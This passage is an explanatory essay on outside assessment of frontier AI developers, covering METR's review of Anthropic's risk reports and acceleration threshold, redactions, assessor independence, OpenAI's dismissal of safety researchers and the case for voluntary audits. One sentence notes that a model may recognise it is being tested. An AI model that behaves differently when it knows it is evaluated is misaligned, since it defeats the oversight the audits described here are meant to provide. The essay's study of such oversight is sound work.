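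METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about that figure. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the explanation. Most, but not all, of the METR team supported the overall conclusion.

### The disagreement over the threshold

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as two conditions. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

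In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR could also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

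In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

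The dispute illustrates what an outside reader of internal documents can add. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's private analysis supported. A threshold of exactly two is little use when the measurement could easily be off by half. A better framework would specify what the company must do while the threshold lies within the range of plausible estimates.

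On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The framework allows either basis. Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, so the timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

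METR had found a different kind of fault earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review may have improved the published argument without changing the conclusion.

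### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

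That reason deserves to be taken seriously. If the worry is that AI progress is becoming too fast to control, publishing ways to speed it up could make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

But the same information is commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

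METR controlled the conclusions, which is better than letting the company edit them. The arrangement is still weaker than that of an ordinary notified body under the AI Act, because a national authority can ask to see that body's file. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions as a condition of the assessment, but wanted the US Congress to subpoena the full report. A routine duty to show the unredacted version to a government body, or to a second evaluator bound by confidentiality, would achieve much the same without a political fight each time.

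### Whether METR is independent enough

METR is not paid, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that others remain. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

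METR's November reports partly answer the first charge, because a captured assessor would probably not have published that its host had understated its results and removed most of the best evidence. They do not answer the last charge, because an assessor that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to choose its words carefully, even if it does not act on it.

Anthropic had already begun to widen METR's access before those reports appeared. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy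 Accenture. Accenture announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so its role will show how strictly Anthropic applies its independence condition.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors learn a great deal from talking with staff, but doing so can be risky for the staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

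OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke policies on handling sensitive information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

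Both accounts could be partly true. A company can legitimately punish an employee who sends trade secrets through an insecure channel, even to an evaluator it has invited. But if the rules are vague, staff cannot know which answers to an assessor might get them fired, and cautious people will say less. The next assessor may then hold all the planned interviews but learn much less from them, without being able to tell.

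The law gives employees in this position limited protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. It does not extend this protection to reports made to a private evaluator such as METR. Legislators could add evaluators whom the developer has engaged. Even without new legislation, a developer and its assessor could agree in writing which staff may speak freely, through which channels, and who decides whether a disclosure has gone beyond what the agreement allows. The assessor could publish the agreement so that the rules are known before any dispute.

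### Who audits the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what the client wants tested and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

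Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of their work, and reports that state their scope and limits. As chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, she would benefit if developers had to use accredited assessors. The article discloses this. Her proposals are still sensible, and most resemble conditions that the AI Act already imposes on notified bodies.

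Accreditation would be harder to apply here than Desai suggests. An accreditation body needs agreed criteria for good work, and few people have audited a frontier developer. Rules modelled on financial auditing or cybersecurity could also favour firms experienced in checking company controls over small research groups that understand the models. A strict test of social independence might exclude METR but admit a large accounting firm that might not notice when a model recognises it is being tested. Desai argues that assessments need both kinds of expertise. A team drawn from two organisations may be the most practical way to get both for now.

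### The case for starting with voluntary audits

When the accord was signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start". Companies often say this about unenforceable promises, but there are good reasons to start before the rules are settled.

Nobody yet knows what the rules for auditing these developers should be. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A law that fixed the tests today might make companies repeat poor ones for years. METR's comparison of the public and private risk reports was useful because its staff could follow the evidence, and a checklist written in 2025 would probably not have included that comparison.

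Voluntary assessments also give assessors experience. Developers in Illinois will need independent auditors in 2028, and assessors who start in early 2027 could complete one or two rounds before then. Companies would learn which records they need to keep. A developer may also show more to an evaluator it trusts than to an inspector whose report could lead to a fine, though this argument is weaker for a company that wants to hide problems.

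Critics argue that voluntary audits postpone stronger measures. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A company can drop a voluntary audit in the year when the findings would be most embarrassing, and a competitor that never agreed to one has lower costs. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law but sets no date for that decision.

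The value of the voluntary stage depends largely on what the companies publish. They could make their first audits much more informative without revealing trade secrets. Each could name its auditor, disclose what it pays the auditor and any other business between them, describe the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and set a date for the report. The auditor could report how many requests the company refused and whether redactions removed evidence that the audit's conclusions depended on. METR has already disclosed several of these things about its work at Anthropic, so the other signatories would struggle to argue that such disclosure is impossible.
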